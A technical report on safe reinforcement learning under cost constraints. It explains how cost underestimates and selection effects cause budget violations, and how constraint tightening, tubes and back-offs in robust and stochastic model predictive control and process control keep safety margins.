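*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents exceeded their cost budgets and by how much. The agents adapt to a new task by reading their own history of actions, rewards and costs, without changing the network's weights. Safe Algorithm Distillation (Safe AD) trains a network to imitate a teacher that explores and then exploits a task within a cost budget. A-Lag adds a prediction of each action's immediate cost and makes costly actions less likely, using a Lagrange multiplier that it updates by dual ascent after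 every episode.

In the Ant task, a four-legged robot incurs a cost when it exceeds a speed limit that it must discover. Each deployment lasted ten episodes, and the budget varied between 0 and 15 across deployments, averaging about 7.5. The results cover 30 test tasks and three training seeds. The Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) is an older method that takes the desired reward and cost as inputs. The average overrun is the excess cost divided by the violation rate.

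| Method in Ant | Mean cost | Violation rate | Average overrun when over | Excess cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe AD | 5.55 | 0.356 | 6 | 2.17 |
| A-Lag, multiplier fixed at 0 | 3.54 | 0.210 | 7 | 1.56 |
| A-Lag | 4.08 | 0.184 | 12 | 2.23 |
| CDT | 43.24 | 0.364 | 111 | 40.5 |

A-Lag went over budget about half as often as Safe AD, but by about twice as much each time, so the two had almost the same excess cost. CDT went over budget about as often as Safe AD, but its excess cost was nearly 19 times as high. The mean cost can also be misleading, since Safe AD's mean was well below the average budget even though more than a third of its episodes went over.

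Switching on A-Lag's multiplier reduced the number of violations in Ant but increased the excess cost. Kwon and colleagues point out that the method predicts only the cost of the next step, so penalising actions with a high predicted cost doesn't guarantee a lower cost for the episode. In HalfCheetah, a similar task with a two-legged robot, A-Lag exceeded the budget in 15.8% of episodes and Safe AD in 12.3%, but A-Lag's violations were smaller, with an excess cost of 1.99 compared with 2.46.

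## What happens when the cost is underestimated?

Write Ĵ_C(π) for the estimated cost of a policy and u(π) = J_C(π) − Ĵ_C(π) for the underestimate, which is negative when the estimate is too high. Let π̂ be the policy that the algorithm chooses, and let s = d − Ĵ_C(π̂) be the slack it appears to have. Then

J_C(π̂) = Ĵ_C(π̂) + u(π̂) = d − s + u(π̂)

If the estimated constraint is active, the slack s is zero, and the true cost exceeds the limit by the full underestimate u(π̂). If there is slack, the true cost exceeds the limit only when the underestimate is larger than s, so the violation is max(0, u(π̂) − s).

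The chosen policy rarely leaves slack in the estimated budget, because a learned model of the environment is itself a CMDP, and the best policy in a CMDP usually uses the whole budget. The formula includes only the underestimate of the chosen policy's cost. Errors in the estimated costs of other policies matter only because they affect which policy the algorithm chooses.

### The courier with a wrong estimate

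Suppose the courier's fast route costs 48 but the estimate is 40. The algorithm picks the half-and-half mixture, whose estimated cost is 25. Its true cost is half of 48 plus half of 10, or 29. The violation is 4, half of the estimation error of 8, because the courier takes the fast route on only half of its deliveries. If the estimate for the slow route were also 8 too low, the violation would be the full 8.

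This error doesn't average out over more deliveries, because every delivery uses the same policy. Over 1,000 deliveries, the courier incurs about 4,000 more units of cost than the limit allows. Enforcing a limit about 3.2 units lower would have prevented this.

A cost estimate that is right on average can still lead the agent to exceed its budget on average. Suppose the fast route truly costs 40 and the estimate is equally likely to be 32 or 48. The algorithm takes the fast route with probability 15/(estimate − 10), which brings the estimated cost to 25 in both cases.

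| True cost of fast route | Estimate | Share of fast deliveries | Estimated cost of policy | True cost of policy | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 50% | 25 | 25 | 7 |
| 48 | 40 | 50% | 25 | 29 | 7 |
| 40 | 32 | 68% | 25 | 30.5 | 8.1 |
| 40 | 48 | 39% | 25 | 21.8 | 6.4 |

The last two rows have an average true cost of 26.1. The low estimate raises the share of fast deliveries by 18 percentage points, while the high one lowers it by only 11. The courier therefore uses the fast route most when its cost is underestimated, so underestimates count more in the average. For small errors, the average excess is roughly the variance of the estimate divided by 60, so halving the error cuts the excess to a quarter.

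The excess averages 1.1 but varies between couriers, so a designer who trains only one has a 50% chance of deploying a policy that is 5.5 over the limit.

A larger error can make the limit seem not to matter. If the estimate for the fast route is 20, the courier always takes that route and appears to stay 5 below the limit. But the estimate is 20 too low, so the courier actually exceeds the limit by 15.

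### Errors in a learned model

When the estimate comes from a learned model, the underestimate has two parts. Shmueli and Shperberg (2026), in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, prove an exact formula for the gap between real cost and the cost of episodes that a model simulates. For a single agent and an undiscounted episode, it amounts to

u(π) = E[ Σ_t (c_t − ĉ_t) + Σ_t (V̂(s_{t+1}) − Ê V̂) ]

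Here c_t is the real expected cost of step t, and ĉ_t is the model's prediction of it. V̂(s_{t+1}) is the model's predicted cost for the rest of the episode from the state the agent actually reaches next, and Ê V̂ averages that prediction over the model's predicted next states. The outer average, E, is over real episodes. The formula holds because the model's predicted remaining cost at each step equals ĉ_t plus Ê V̂. When the differences between successive predictions are summed along a real episode, every prediction cancels except the first, which is the estimated cost.

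Suppose a delivery takes 100 steps and the model underestimates the cost of each step by 0.02. The estimate for the whole delivery is then 2 too low. If the model also misses a 1% chance at each step of getting stuck in a crowd, which would add 5 to the remaining cost, the estimate is too low by another 0.05 per step, or 5 in total. This second error grows with the cost of the unforeseen event, so a small error in a probability can matter more than a visible error in the cost function.

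Both parts are averages over the states that the agent really visits under the new policy, including any that the training data rarely covered.

### Measured cost and predicted cost

Many algorithms use more than one cost estimate. They use a cost critic or a learned model to identify high-cost actions for the policy, but update the Lagrange multiplier with a separate estimate, often the average cost of recent episodes. Dual ascent settles only when this second estimate averages the budget d, so if the estimate is too low, the true average cost exceeds d by the same amount.

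Shmueli and Shperberg train a team of agents on simulated episodes but update the multiplier using the cost of real ones. SafeDreamer, an earlier method for single agents, updates the multiplier using simulated cost when it trains its policy in simulation. If the model underestimates that cost, the agent can exceed its budget by the full amount of the underestimate. In Shmueli and Shperberg's method, a model that halves every cost does no harm, because the method rescales its cost estimates before the multiplier acts on them.

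Measured cost can't correct every kind of error, though. If the model predicts zero cost for an event, the penalty stays at zero however high the multiplier is, so the policy update doesn't teach the agent to avoid that event. The multiplier may rise and instead suppress other behaviour whose cost the model predicts correctly.

Incomplete training can also cause a violation, in which case s is negative. In one of Shmueli and Shperberg's continuous-control tasks, the agent exceeded a tight cost limit with a learned multiplier, but met the limit and earned the same reward with a fixed multiplier that weighted cost and reward equally. This suggests that the model's cost estimates were good enough and that the learned multiplier had risen too slowly, although the comparison covered only one task per benchmark.

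### Why the chosen policy is likely to be an underestimated one

An optimiser is more likely to select a policy whose cost has been underestimated. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect for a decision maker who picks the option with the highest estimated value. Even if each estimate is unbiased, the chosen option is worth less than its estimate on average, because overestimating an option's value makes it more likely to be chosen.

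The same argument applies to an agent that picks the option with the lowest estimated cost. Let i be that option, and let j be the one with the lowest true cost. With c for true cost and ĉ for estimated cost,

c_i − ĉ_i ≥ c_j − ĉ_i ≥ c_j − ĉ_j

The first step holds because no option truly costs less than j, and the second because no option has a lower estimate than i. If the estimates are unbiased, the right-hand side averages zero, so the underestimate of the chosen option's cost averages zero or more. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives this proof for values instead of costs.

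Suppose the courier has five fast routes through the square, each with a reward of 10 and a true cost of 40. The cost estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 8, which is roughly what averaging six deliveries gives if the cost of a single delivery has a standard deviation of 20. Each estimate is unbiased, but the algorithm uses the route with the lowest one. According to figures from Smith and Winkler that Ben-Haim reproduces, the lowest of five such estimates is too low by an average of 1.16 standard deviations, or about 9.3 here.

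The lowest estimate is therefore 30.7 on average. At that estimate, the courier takes the route on 72% of deliveries and has a true cost of 31.7. With only one fast route, the chance of exceeding the limit would be 50%. With five, the courier stays within the limit only if all five estimates are too high, which has a probability of 1 in 32. The chance of exceeding the limit therefore rises to 97%, even though each estimate is as accurate as before.

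The expected error grows with the number of options, but more and more slowly. It is 0.56 standard deviations for two options, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten. It is smaller when the options truly differ, because the best one is then more likely to be chosen for its true value. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected their original numbers for this case, which showed the error shrinking too quickly as the true values moved apart. With three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected error is 0.54 standard deviations, not the 0.22 originally published.

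The selection effect is weaker when all the options share the same errors. If the designers underestimate how crowded the square is, they underestimate the cost of all five fast routes by the same amount, and picking the lowest estimate adds no further bias. But the shared error still applies in full to the chosen route, so the violation can still be large.

### Selection by a budget test

*Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* points out that requiring the estimated cost to be within the budget is enough to favour underestimates, even if the agent doesn't minimise cost.

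The paper (2026) treats this as an instance of Smith and Winkler's result: a disproportionate number of the options that pass the test do so because their cost estimates happened to be too low.

Suppose the courier must pick one route and keep to it. One safe route truly fits the budget, and 20 others earn more but have a true cost of 38 each. With the same errors as before, each of the 20 has a 5% chance of an estimate below 25, and the chance that at least one does is about 66%. When that happens, the algorithm picks that route over the safe one because it earns more, and the courier ends up 13 over the limit. Searching more options for higher reward gives the algorithm more chances to find a costly one that looks affordable.

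*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post, stresses that the decisions themselves needn't be bad, even though the forecast of how well they will turn out is wrong. A person choosing among equally good options loses nothing by taking the one with the highest estimate. A cost limit changes this, because the forecast then determines which options the agent may use and how often. A reader's comment on the post gives a closer parallel, in which the lowest bidder for a contract has probably underestimated the cost and will lose money on the job.

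The effect can build up over a sequence of choices. Suppose a route has ten crossings, and at each one the courier picks whichever of two equally costly sides has the lower estimate. If each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1, the expected underestimate is 0.56 per crossing, or 5.6 for the route. On a path fixed in advance, the errors would average zero. Cost critics can acquire a similar bias. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reports measurements of it in both CPO and the PID Lagrangian method.

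### Tiny errors in linear programmes

In some problems, an error too small to notice in the data causes a very large constraint violation. In *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000) solved 90 linear programmes from NETLIB, a widely used collection of test problems. They then changed the data slightly and checked whether each solution still satisfied the constraints.

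One of the problems, PILOT4, has 1,000 variables and 410 constraints. Constraint 372 requires a weighted sum of variables to be at least 23.387405, and the optimal solution meets it with no slack. Weights such as −8.598819 probably describe some technical process, and nobody is likely to know them to seven digits. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski assumed these weights were accurate to within 0.1%. In the worst case, the sum fell short by about 450% of the required value. With independent random errors, the solution broke the constraint in half of 1,000 samples, and by more than 150% in 18% of all samples.

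The identity predicts a failure rate of one half for symmetric errors at an active constraint. The solution values in *Robust Optimization*, a 2009 book by Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski, explain why the failures were so large. The constraint subtracts uncertain terms totaling about 104,935 from an exact term of about 104,958, leaving 23.4. A 0.1% error in the uncertain terms is about 105, or 4.5 times the remainder.

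Ben-Tal and Nemirovski tested the whole collection of 90 problems with random errors of only 0.01%. They treated weights as exact if they appeared in equality constraints or were simple fractions with denominators of at most 100. In 13 problems, the original solution violated at least one constraint by more than 50% of its required value. In six of those the violation exceeded 100%, and in PILOT4 it reached 210,000%. Solutions built to withstand errors of 0.1% worsened the objective by less than 1% in every problem.

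Errors in carrying out a solution have the same effect as errors in the data. *Robust optimization* (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 2002) describes an antenna made of 40 rings, designed by choosing a weight for each. The antenna's response had to stay between 0.9 and 1 in the wanted directions and be as small as possible in most others. The optimal design reduced the unwanted response to 0.018. In 100 simulated antennas with random errors of up to 0.1% in the weights, the unwanted response rose to between 97 and 536. Even with perfect cost estimates, a faulty random-number generator that sent the courier on the fast route for 55% of deliveries instead of 50% would raise the true cost to 26.5.

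A CMDP with nonnegative costs is safe from the kind of cancellation found in PILOT4. If the transition probabilities are right and every cost is within 0.1% of its true value, the total is too. Small errors in the probabilities of rare events are more dangerous. Suppose that a collision costs 100, a delivery takes 400 steps, and the estimated chance of a collision is 0.1% per step. The estimated cost is 40. If the true chance is 0.2%, only a tenth of a percentage point higher, the true cost is 80.

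### Overestimates cost reward and underestimates cost safety

When the courier's estimate for the fast route is 8 too high, the courier leaves 3.2 units of budget unspent and earns 0.6 less than it could. When the estimate is 8 too low, the courier exceeds the limit by 5.5 and earns 1.1 more. A designer who watches only the reward and the estimated cost will think the second policy is better, since its reward is higher and both policies have an estimated cost of exactly 25.

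At the courier's shadow price of 0.2, the Lagrangian has the same value for every mixture of the two routes, so it doesn't reveal the problem either. That price doesn't measure how much a violation harms pedestrians.

The possible losses also differ in size. However much the algorithm overestimates the fast route's cost, the courier can still take the slow route and earn 4, which is 3 less than the optimum. An underestimate can push the true cost over the limit by any amount. If the fast route truly cost 400 and the estimate were 40, the half-and-half mixture would cost 205. Overestimates are more serious when they affect the safest policy. If the estimate for the slow route is too high by more than the Slater gap of 15, no policy appears to meet the limit, and dual ascent keeps raising the price without finding one that does.

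Experience tends to correct underestimates sooner than overestimates, because an agent takes the costly option more often when it underestimates the cost. A courier that underestimates the cost of the fast route soon gathers the data to correct its estimate, but it incurs the extra cost in the meantime. If it instead overestimates the cost at 160, it takes the fast route on only one delivery in ten and learns about the mistake more slowly. Once training stops and the policy is fixed, new data no longer correct either error.

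## How does robust predictive control keep a margin?

Control engineers face the same problem in model predictive control (MPC), which plans ahead with a model of the system and revises the plan at every step. *Once upon a time step* (Parsi, Bartos and colleagues, 2023) lists oil refineries, autonomous vehicles, robots and supply chains among the uses of MPC. MPC constraints usually apply to the system's state at every step, such as its temperature or speed, rather than to an expected total. Robust MPC keeps a safety margin, which engineers calculate from the largest disturbance they expect.

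At each step, the controller measures the current state and uses the model to predict the next N steps, called the prediction horizon, under different sequences of inputs. It picks the sequence with the best predicted performance among those that keep every predicted state and input within its limits. It applies only the first input of that sequence, then measures the new state and plans again.

Suppose a tank overflows at 10 metres, and the plant runs better the fuller the tank is. At each step, a pump changes the level x by u, and unpredictable demand changes it by w, which lies between −1 and 1:

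x′ = x + u + w

A controller that ignores w will plan to fill the tank to exactly 10 metres and hold it there. The first positive disturbance makes the tank overflow. The controller then measures the excess and replans to pump it out, which stops errors from piling up. But the new plan also aims for 10 metres, so the next positive disturbance causes another overflow. If w is positive as often as it is negative, the tank overflows at half of all steps.

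### Splitting the state into a plan and an error

Parsi, Anagnostaras and colleagues (2022), in *Computationally efficient robust MPC using optimized constraint tightening*, describe a remedy that Chisci, Rossiter and Zappa published in 2001. For a linear system x′ = Ax + Bu + w, write the state as x = z + e, where z is the planned state and e is the error. The input is u = v + Ke, where v is the planned input and K is a fixed feedback gain that pushes the system back towards the plan. Substituting these gives

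z′ = Az + Bv

e′ = (A + BK)e + w

The error doesn't depend on the plan, so a designer can work out how large it may become before the controller ever runs. Each plan starts from the measured state, where the error is zero. After i steps the error is

e_i = w_{i−1} + (A + BK) w_{i−2} + … + (A + BK)^{i−1} w_0

Let E_i be the set of all values that e_i can take when every disturbance stays within its bounds. The tightened constraint for step i allows a planned state z only if z + e satisfies the original constraint for every e in E_i. For a single linear constraint h·x ≤ b, tightening lowers b by the largest value of h·e over E_i.

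For the tank, A and B are both 1. With K = −0.5, the pump removes half of the error at each step, so e′ = 0.5e + w. The error is at most 1 after one step, 1.5 after two and 1.75 after three. After i steps the bound is 2(1 − 0.5^i), which approaches 2. The limit on the planned level is therefore 9 metres one step ahead, then 8.5, then 8.25, and it approaches 8.

Without feedback, the error would follow e′ = e + w, and its bound would grow by 1 at each step. The planned level ten steps ahead could then be no higher than zero. The feedback term keeps the margin small because it accounts for the controller's ability to correct errors later.

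Those corrections use up some of the pump's capacity. If the pump can change the level by at most 3 metres per step, the planned change can be up to 3 metres now, but only 2.5 at the next step, then 2.25, and eventually 2. With K = −1, the pump would correct the whole error at once and the limit on the planned level would stay at 9, but a full metre of capacity would be reserved from the next step onwards.

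Tightening protects the tank only against disturbances up to the assumed bound on w, so underestimating that bound can still cause a violation. If the planned level is 9 and the disturbance is 1.3, the level reaches 10.3.

### Tubes

The error sets around the planned path form a tube that contains every path the system might take. *Region of Attraction Estimation for Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2026), by Fici, Wahby and colleagues, uses a widening tube for a simulated two-wheeled balancing robot. The tube's width at step i, δ_i, follows δ_{i+1} = 0.815 δ_i + δ_1, the same pattern as the tank's error bound. The robot corrects a smaller share of its error at each step than the tank does, so the tube widens to about 5.3 times its first-step width over the 20-step horizon.

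*Parallel Explicit Tube Model Predictive Control* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) describes a tube of constant width that Mayne, Seron and Raković proposed in 2005. The tube uses a set Z that the error e can never leave. If e is in Z, then (A + BK)e + w is also in Z for every allowed disturbance w. For the tank, Z runs from −2 to 2, because half of 2 plus a disturbance of 1 is again 2. The planned level must therefore stay at or below 8 at every step.

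In this version, the plan can start from any z₀ for which x − z₀ lies in Z, not just from the measured state x. If the measured level is 9.6, the plan can start at 8 with an error of 1.6, and the pump adds a correction of −0.8 to its planned input. A tube of constant width is simpler than one that widens, but it makes the near-term limits stricter than necessary. Parsi and colleagues (2022) cite a comparison in which the widening tube performed slightly better.

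### Making sure that a plan always exists

A controller that looks only N steps ahead can reach a state where it can no longer meet its constraints. For example, a car that plans two seconds ahead but needs four seconds to stop may have no acceptable plan by the time a wall comes within its horizon. Engineers therefore want recursive feasibility, meaning that if the controller can find a plan now, it can also find one at the next step, whatever disturbance occurs.

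Constraint tightening ensures this by leaving just enough room to reuse the old plan. Suppose the tank's planned levels for the next three steps are 9, 8.5 and 8.25, each at its limit. A disturbance of +1 then raises the level at the next step to 10. The controller can drop the first step of the old plan and shift the rest by the part of the disturbance that feedback has not yet removed. The planned 8.5 becomes 8.5 + 0.5 = 9, and the planned 8.25 becomes 8.25 + 0.25 = 8.5, which are the limits for one and two steps ahead. In general, the limits for i and i + 1 steps ahead differ by 0.5^i, the most that one disturbance can still contribute after i corrections.

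The shifted plan is one step short, so the designer also needs a terminal set, a set of states where the plan must end. From anywhere in this set, a simple feedback rule must supply the missing step without breaking a tightened constraint, and the new plan must also end in the set. With a three-step horizon, the tank's terminal set can include levels up to 8.25 if the feedback rule halves the distance to a target of 8. From 8.25, the rule brings the level to 8.125, and the remaining effect of the disturbance adds at most 0.125. The new plan therefore ends at 8.25 or lower, and the same argument holds at every later step.

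Recursive feasibility also guarantees that the real system satisfies its constraints, because a plan exists at every step and each plan must satisfy the original constraints at the measured state it starts from. Parsi and colleagues proved this in 2023 and used it to design smaller margins. Their margins only need to ensure that a plan exists after the next disturbance, whereas earlier methods allow for every disturbance over the whole horizon. The researchers choose the margins in advance by solving a difficult optimisation problem, and report better performance and about ten times less computation during operation than existing methods.

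Designers often soften the constraints by letting the controller break a limit at a large penalty, as Fici and colleagues do for their balancing robot. The controller can then always find a plan, but that plan satisfies the tightened constraints only if it incurs no penalty.

### Conservatism and computing time

With a larger margin, the controller can find a plan from fewer starting states. Better feedback can reduce the margin. Goulart, Kerrigan and Maciejowski (2006) let the controller choose its future responses to disturbances each time it plans, but the number of variables grows with the square of the horizon. Parsi and colleagues (2022) instead chose these responses once, in advance, to make the margins as small as possible.

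They compared the methods on one mass on a spring and on a chain of three masses. Their method found plans from more starting states than the fixed-feedback method of Chisci and colleagues, and took about a tenth as much computing time as the fully flexible method. In one case it initially covered fewer starting states than the fixed-feedback method, because making the margins small overall doesn't always enlarge the usable region. Requiring every margin to be no larger than under fixed feedback solved this. In a test on the single mass, the two methods' performance differed by at most 0.5%, so the main benefit was the larger set of starting states.

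The shape of the tube also matters when the model itself is uncertain. In *Linear robust adaptive model predictive control*, Köhler, Andina and colleagues (2019) compared several tubes for a mass on a spring whose stiffness and damping were known only within certain ranges. All the tubes followed the same planned path. The table gives their size at the end of a 14-step horizon.

| Tube | Variables to optimise | Inequality constraints | Final tube size |
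|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed shape that grows or shrinks, with detailed error tracking | 18,173 | 18,228 | 0.75 |
| Each side moves separately | 266 | 1,092 | 0.83 |
| Fixed shape that grows or shrinks, with simpler error bounds | 30 | 1,092 | 0.87 |
| The same, with a rougher bound on model error | 30 | 336 | 2.48 |
| No tube | 14 | 84 | – |

The tube of size 0.87 is about 16% larger than the most precise one but needs only about 1/600 as many variables. Further simplifying the bound on model error makes the tube almost three times as large, because model error is the main source of uncertainty in this example. Köhler and colleagues warn that these trade-offs depend heavily on the problem.

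### Replacing the worst case with a quantile

A run of large disturbances in the same direction may be possible but very unlikely. Stochastic MPC can use a smaller margin because it allows a small probability of violation, ε. In *Constraint-Tightening and Stability in Stochastic Model Predictive Control*, Lorenzen, Dabbene and colleagues (2015) lower each limit by a quantile of the error, the value that the error exceeds with probability ε.

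Suppose w is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1, and we allow a 10% chance that the tank overflows at each step. One step ahead, the error has a 10% chance of exceeding 0.8, so the limit is 9.2. Further ahead, the limit falls only to about 9.11, compared with 8 when planning for the worst case.

This smaller margin no longer guarantees that the controller can reuse its old plan. Suppose the controller plans a level of 9.2 for the next step and 9.13 for the one after, and the disturbance is +1. The level rises to 10.2, and shifting the old plan gives 9.63 for the following step, well above the limit of 9.2. The probability of overflow was within 10% when the controller made the old plan, but a large disturbance changes that probability.

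A different plan may still work. If the pump can lower the level by a metre per step, the controller can plan for 9.2 directly, but if it can manage only 0.8 metres, no acceptable plan exists. Lorenzen and colleagues therefore distinguish between being able to reuse the old plan and being able to find any plan.

One way to restore recursive feasibility is to use the quantile for only one disturbance and assume the worst case for the others. For the tank, this gives limits of 9.2, 8.7 and 8.45, approaching 8.2, so most of the benefit disappears.

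| Steps ahead | Worst case, no feedback | Worst case, with feedback | One quantile, the rest worst case | Quantile only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| 2 | 8 | 8.5 | 8.7 | 9.13 |
| 3 | 7 | 8.25 | 8.45 | 9.12 |
| 10 | 0 | 8.00 | 8.20 | 9.11 |

Lorenzen and colleagues keep the quantile limits and add a constraint on the first step of the plan. Whatever the next disturbance is, the system must end up in a set of states from which the controller can always find another plan. For the pump that can lower the level by only 0.8 metres, no such set exists, because a long run of disturbances near +1 would raise the level faster than the pump could lower it. The designer would discover this when computing the set, before using the controller. Another setting limits how often the old plan may fail. Allowing more failures lets the controller start from more states, but it may take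 longer to settle.

They tested the method on a model of a DC-DC converter, a circuit that changes one voltage to another, with a constraint that could be violated up to 20% of the time. Over the first six steps, robust MPC never violated the constraint, an earlier stochastic method violated it 14.4% of the time, and the new method 20%. In a version with more constraints, the new method could start from a region 3.4 times as large as robust MPC's and 1.7 times as large as that of stochastic MPC with the mixed margins.

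The new method performs better partly because it uses the whole 20% allowance. This leaves no room for error in the estimate, as with an expected cost at its limit. If large disturbances are more common than the designer assumed, violations will exceed 20%.

Estimating the quantile from a limited number of samples therefore calls for an extra margin. Lorenzen and colleagues simulate or measure N errors, discard the r largest, and base the limit on the largest one left. To be confident, with probability 1 − β, that the true violation rate is at most ε, they require

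r ≤ εN − √(2εN ln(1/β))

With 1,000 samples, an allowed rate of 10% and 99% confidence, the designer can discard 69 errors instead of 100. With 10,000 samples, the designer can discard 904, or about 9%. More data reduces the extra margin, as long as the samples come from the same conditions as the real disturbances.

### Margins for models learned from data

When engineers learn the model from data, the margin also has to cover the model's errors. Köhler and colleagues start with a range of possible values for each unknown parameter and rule out values that don't fit the measurements. Suppose the tank's pump delivers between 80% and 120% of the commanded flow. The controller commands a rise of 5 metres and measures a rise of 5.5. Demand can shift the level by at most 1 metre either way, so the pump must have delivered between 4.5 and 6.5 metres. Since 4.5 metres is 90% of the command, the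 possible range is now 90% to 120%, and the tube can be narrower.

Köhler and colleagues prove that updating the model while the controller is running doesn't break the argument for recursive feasibility, because the tube around the shifted plan always fits inside the old tube. In their spring example, updating the model clearly improved the controller's tracking and added only about 2% to the computing time.

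The update relies on the disturbance bound being correct. If demand could actually change the level by 1.5 metres, a pump delivering only 80% could also have produced the rise of 5.5. The controller would then have ruled out the true value and narrowed its margin using a wrong model.

In *Data-Driven Koopman MPC Using Mixed Stochastic-Deterministic Tubes*, Zhong, del Rio-Chanona and Petsagkourakis (2025) learn models of nonlinear systems. They add coordinates to the state, such as its square, so that a linear model can approximate how the enlarged state changes. They treat the approximation error separately from random disturbances and assume its worst case. A model error can have the same sign at every step, so we can't assume it will average out.

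For random disturbances, they use a quantile that holds for every probability distribution close enough to the recorded data. They then tighten the later limits further to ensure recursive feasibility. If the tank's learned model could be wrong by up to 0.2 metres per step, the margins for the first three steps would grow by 0.2, 0.3 and 0.35 metres, and the additions for later steps would approach 0.4. With the mixed margins from the table, the first three limits would become 9, 8.4 and 8.1 metres, and later limits would approach 7.8.

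Zhong and colleagues also bound the error in their estimates when data are limited. These bounds are most useful when the data cover the conditions in which the controller will operate. If the tank has always been about half full, its records give little evidence of the model's errors near 9 metres, where the best plans tend to lie.

### Back-off in process control

Chemical engineers call this kind of margin back-off. A plant's most profitable steady operating point usually lies on one or more constraints, such as a maximum temperature or the capacity of a pump. Disturbances would push the plant over those limits, so operators run it a calculated distance inside them. In the early 1990s, Narraway and Perkins used this distance to compare control systems by their effect on profit. They used a linear model to estimate how far disturbances would move the plant from its best steady operating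 point, then moved that point back far enough to keep the plant within its limits.

Suppose a reactor earns more at higher temperatures but must stay below 200°C. If disturbances can move the temperature up to 4 degrees from its target, the operator sets the target to 196°C. A better controller that limits the swings to 1 degree would allow a target of 199°C, and it is worth the extra profit from running 3 degrees hotter. Reinforcement learning researchers have since used such margins, called back-offs, to train policies, tuning them in simulation until violations are rare enough.

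## What changes when tightening is moved to reinforcement learning?

Chemical engineers applied tightening to reinforcement learning most directly, because a batch process such as a fermentation has limits on physical quantities and often comes with a simulator. In *Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization*, Petsagkourakis, Sandoval and colleagues (2020) train a neural network to control such a process. They require all constraints to hold throughout the batch with probability at least 1 − α, so a batch fails if any constraint is breached at any moment.

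Write constraint j at time t as g_j(x_t) ≤ 0. Training uses the stricter version g_j(x_t) + b_{j,t} ≤ 0, where b_{j,t} is the back-off, and subtracts a penalty from the reward for any excess. The penalty depends on the size of the excess, while the target concerns the share of batches with no excess at all. No formula connects the two, so Petsagkourakis and colleagues find the back-offs by trial:

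1. Train a policy with no back-offs.
2. Simulate 1,000 batches. Set each initial back-off to the gap between the average value of g and a high quantile of it.
3. Multiply each constraint's back-offs by a factor, retrain, and simulate 1,000 batches under the new policy.
4. Compute a lower confidence bound on the probability that a batch meets every constraint.
5. Choose new factors and return to step 3, until the bound is close to 1 − α.

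Using one factor per constraint keeps the search small. With two constraints and 12 time intervals, the loop has to find two numbers instead of 24.

Step 5 is a root-finding problem because the designer wants the bound minus the target to equal zero. With a single factor, bisection repeatedly halves an interval that contains the answer. With several factors, Broyden's method estimates slopes from earlier trials. Petsagkourakis and colleagues use Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to all the trials so far and picks the next one where the predicted result is good or very uncertain. This reduces the number of trials, each of which requires training a new policy. Petsagkourakis and colleagues start each round of training from the previous policy, and needed at most 13 rounds.

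The confidence bound also adds a margin. To be 99% confident of a 99% success rate, a designer needs at least 998 successes in 1,000 simulations, not 990. That confidence applies to one policy tested once. If the loop tests 13 policies and keeps one that passes, the chance that an inadequate policy passes by luck could be as high as 13%. A final test on fresh simulations would remove this selection effect.

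### What the back-offs achieved

In the first case study, the policy controls light and nitrate inflow to maximise the final concentration of phycocyanin, a blue pigment that cyanobacteria produce. Nitrate must stay below 800 mg/L, and the ratio of pigment to biomass must stay below 1.1%. The starting concentrations and three process parameters vary randomly. In a second version, the policy learns from a statistical model fitted to only eight batches, without access to the equations.

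Pan, Petsagkourakis and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization*, apply back-offs to Q-learning, a method that predicts the future reward of each action. For each constraint, an additional network predicts the largest value g will reach before the batch ends. The agent considers only actions for which the predicted value of g plus the back-off is at most zero, and takes the one with the highest predicted reward. Pan and colleagues tune the back-offs with Broyden's method and test the agent on the same pigment process and on a chemical reactor with limits on temperature and volume.

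| Case study | Target success rate | Success without back-offs | Success with back-offs | Product without back-offs | Product with back-offs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petsagkourakis and colleagues, known equations | 99% | 51% | 100% | 0.167 | 0.163 |
| Petsagkourakis and colleagues, learned model | 95% | 24% | 97% | 0.171 | 0.153 |
| Pan and colleagues, pigment | 99% | 18% | 99% | 0.169 | 0.166 |
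| Pan and colleagues, reactor | 90% | 56% | 91% | 680 | 532 |

The low success rates without back-offs are typical of policies that sit right at a limit. Back-offs raised these rates but reduced the amount of product by about 2% in two cases, 11% with the learned model and 22% in the reactor, even though the reactor had the loosest target.

Pan and colleagues also tested a predictive controller that ignored uncertainty. It broke a constraint in 53% of pigment batches and 66% of reactor batches. Because this controller had no margin, the comparison is evidence that margins help, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning is better than predictive control.

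In these studies, the simulator might differ from the real plant. Mowbray, Petsagkourakis and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control*, address this mismatch for a process in which microalgae produce lutein, another pigment. They fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a variance with each prediction, to 32 simulated batches. The variance supplies the initial back-offs through an inequality that holds for any distribution. If ι is the allowed probability of breaking one constraint, the back-off is

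√((1 − ι)/ι) × the standard deviation of the constrained quantity

Dividing the overall allowance of 0.1% among three constraints leaves 0.033% for each. That requires a back-off of about 55 standard deviations, whereas 3.4 would be enough for a normal distribution. Mowbray and colleagues therefore multiply the back-offs by factors between 0 and 1, which they tune with Bayesian optimisation.

The final policy met every constraint in 500 simulations of the learned model and in 500 of the "real" process, which was itself simulated with the original equations. Its reward on the real process was 15.23, about 8% less than that of plans computed in advance without allowing for uncertainty, but those plans met all the constraints in at most 7% of batches. The 500 successes give 99% confidence that the success rate is at least about 99.1%. Confirming the target of 99.9% with the same confidence would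 take around 4,600 simulations without a failure. Mowbray and colleagues warn that performance is likely to suffer if a batch starts from conditions that the training simulations didn't cover well.

### Offsets from temporal-difference errors

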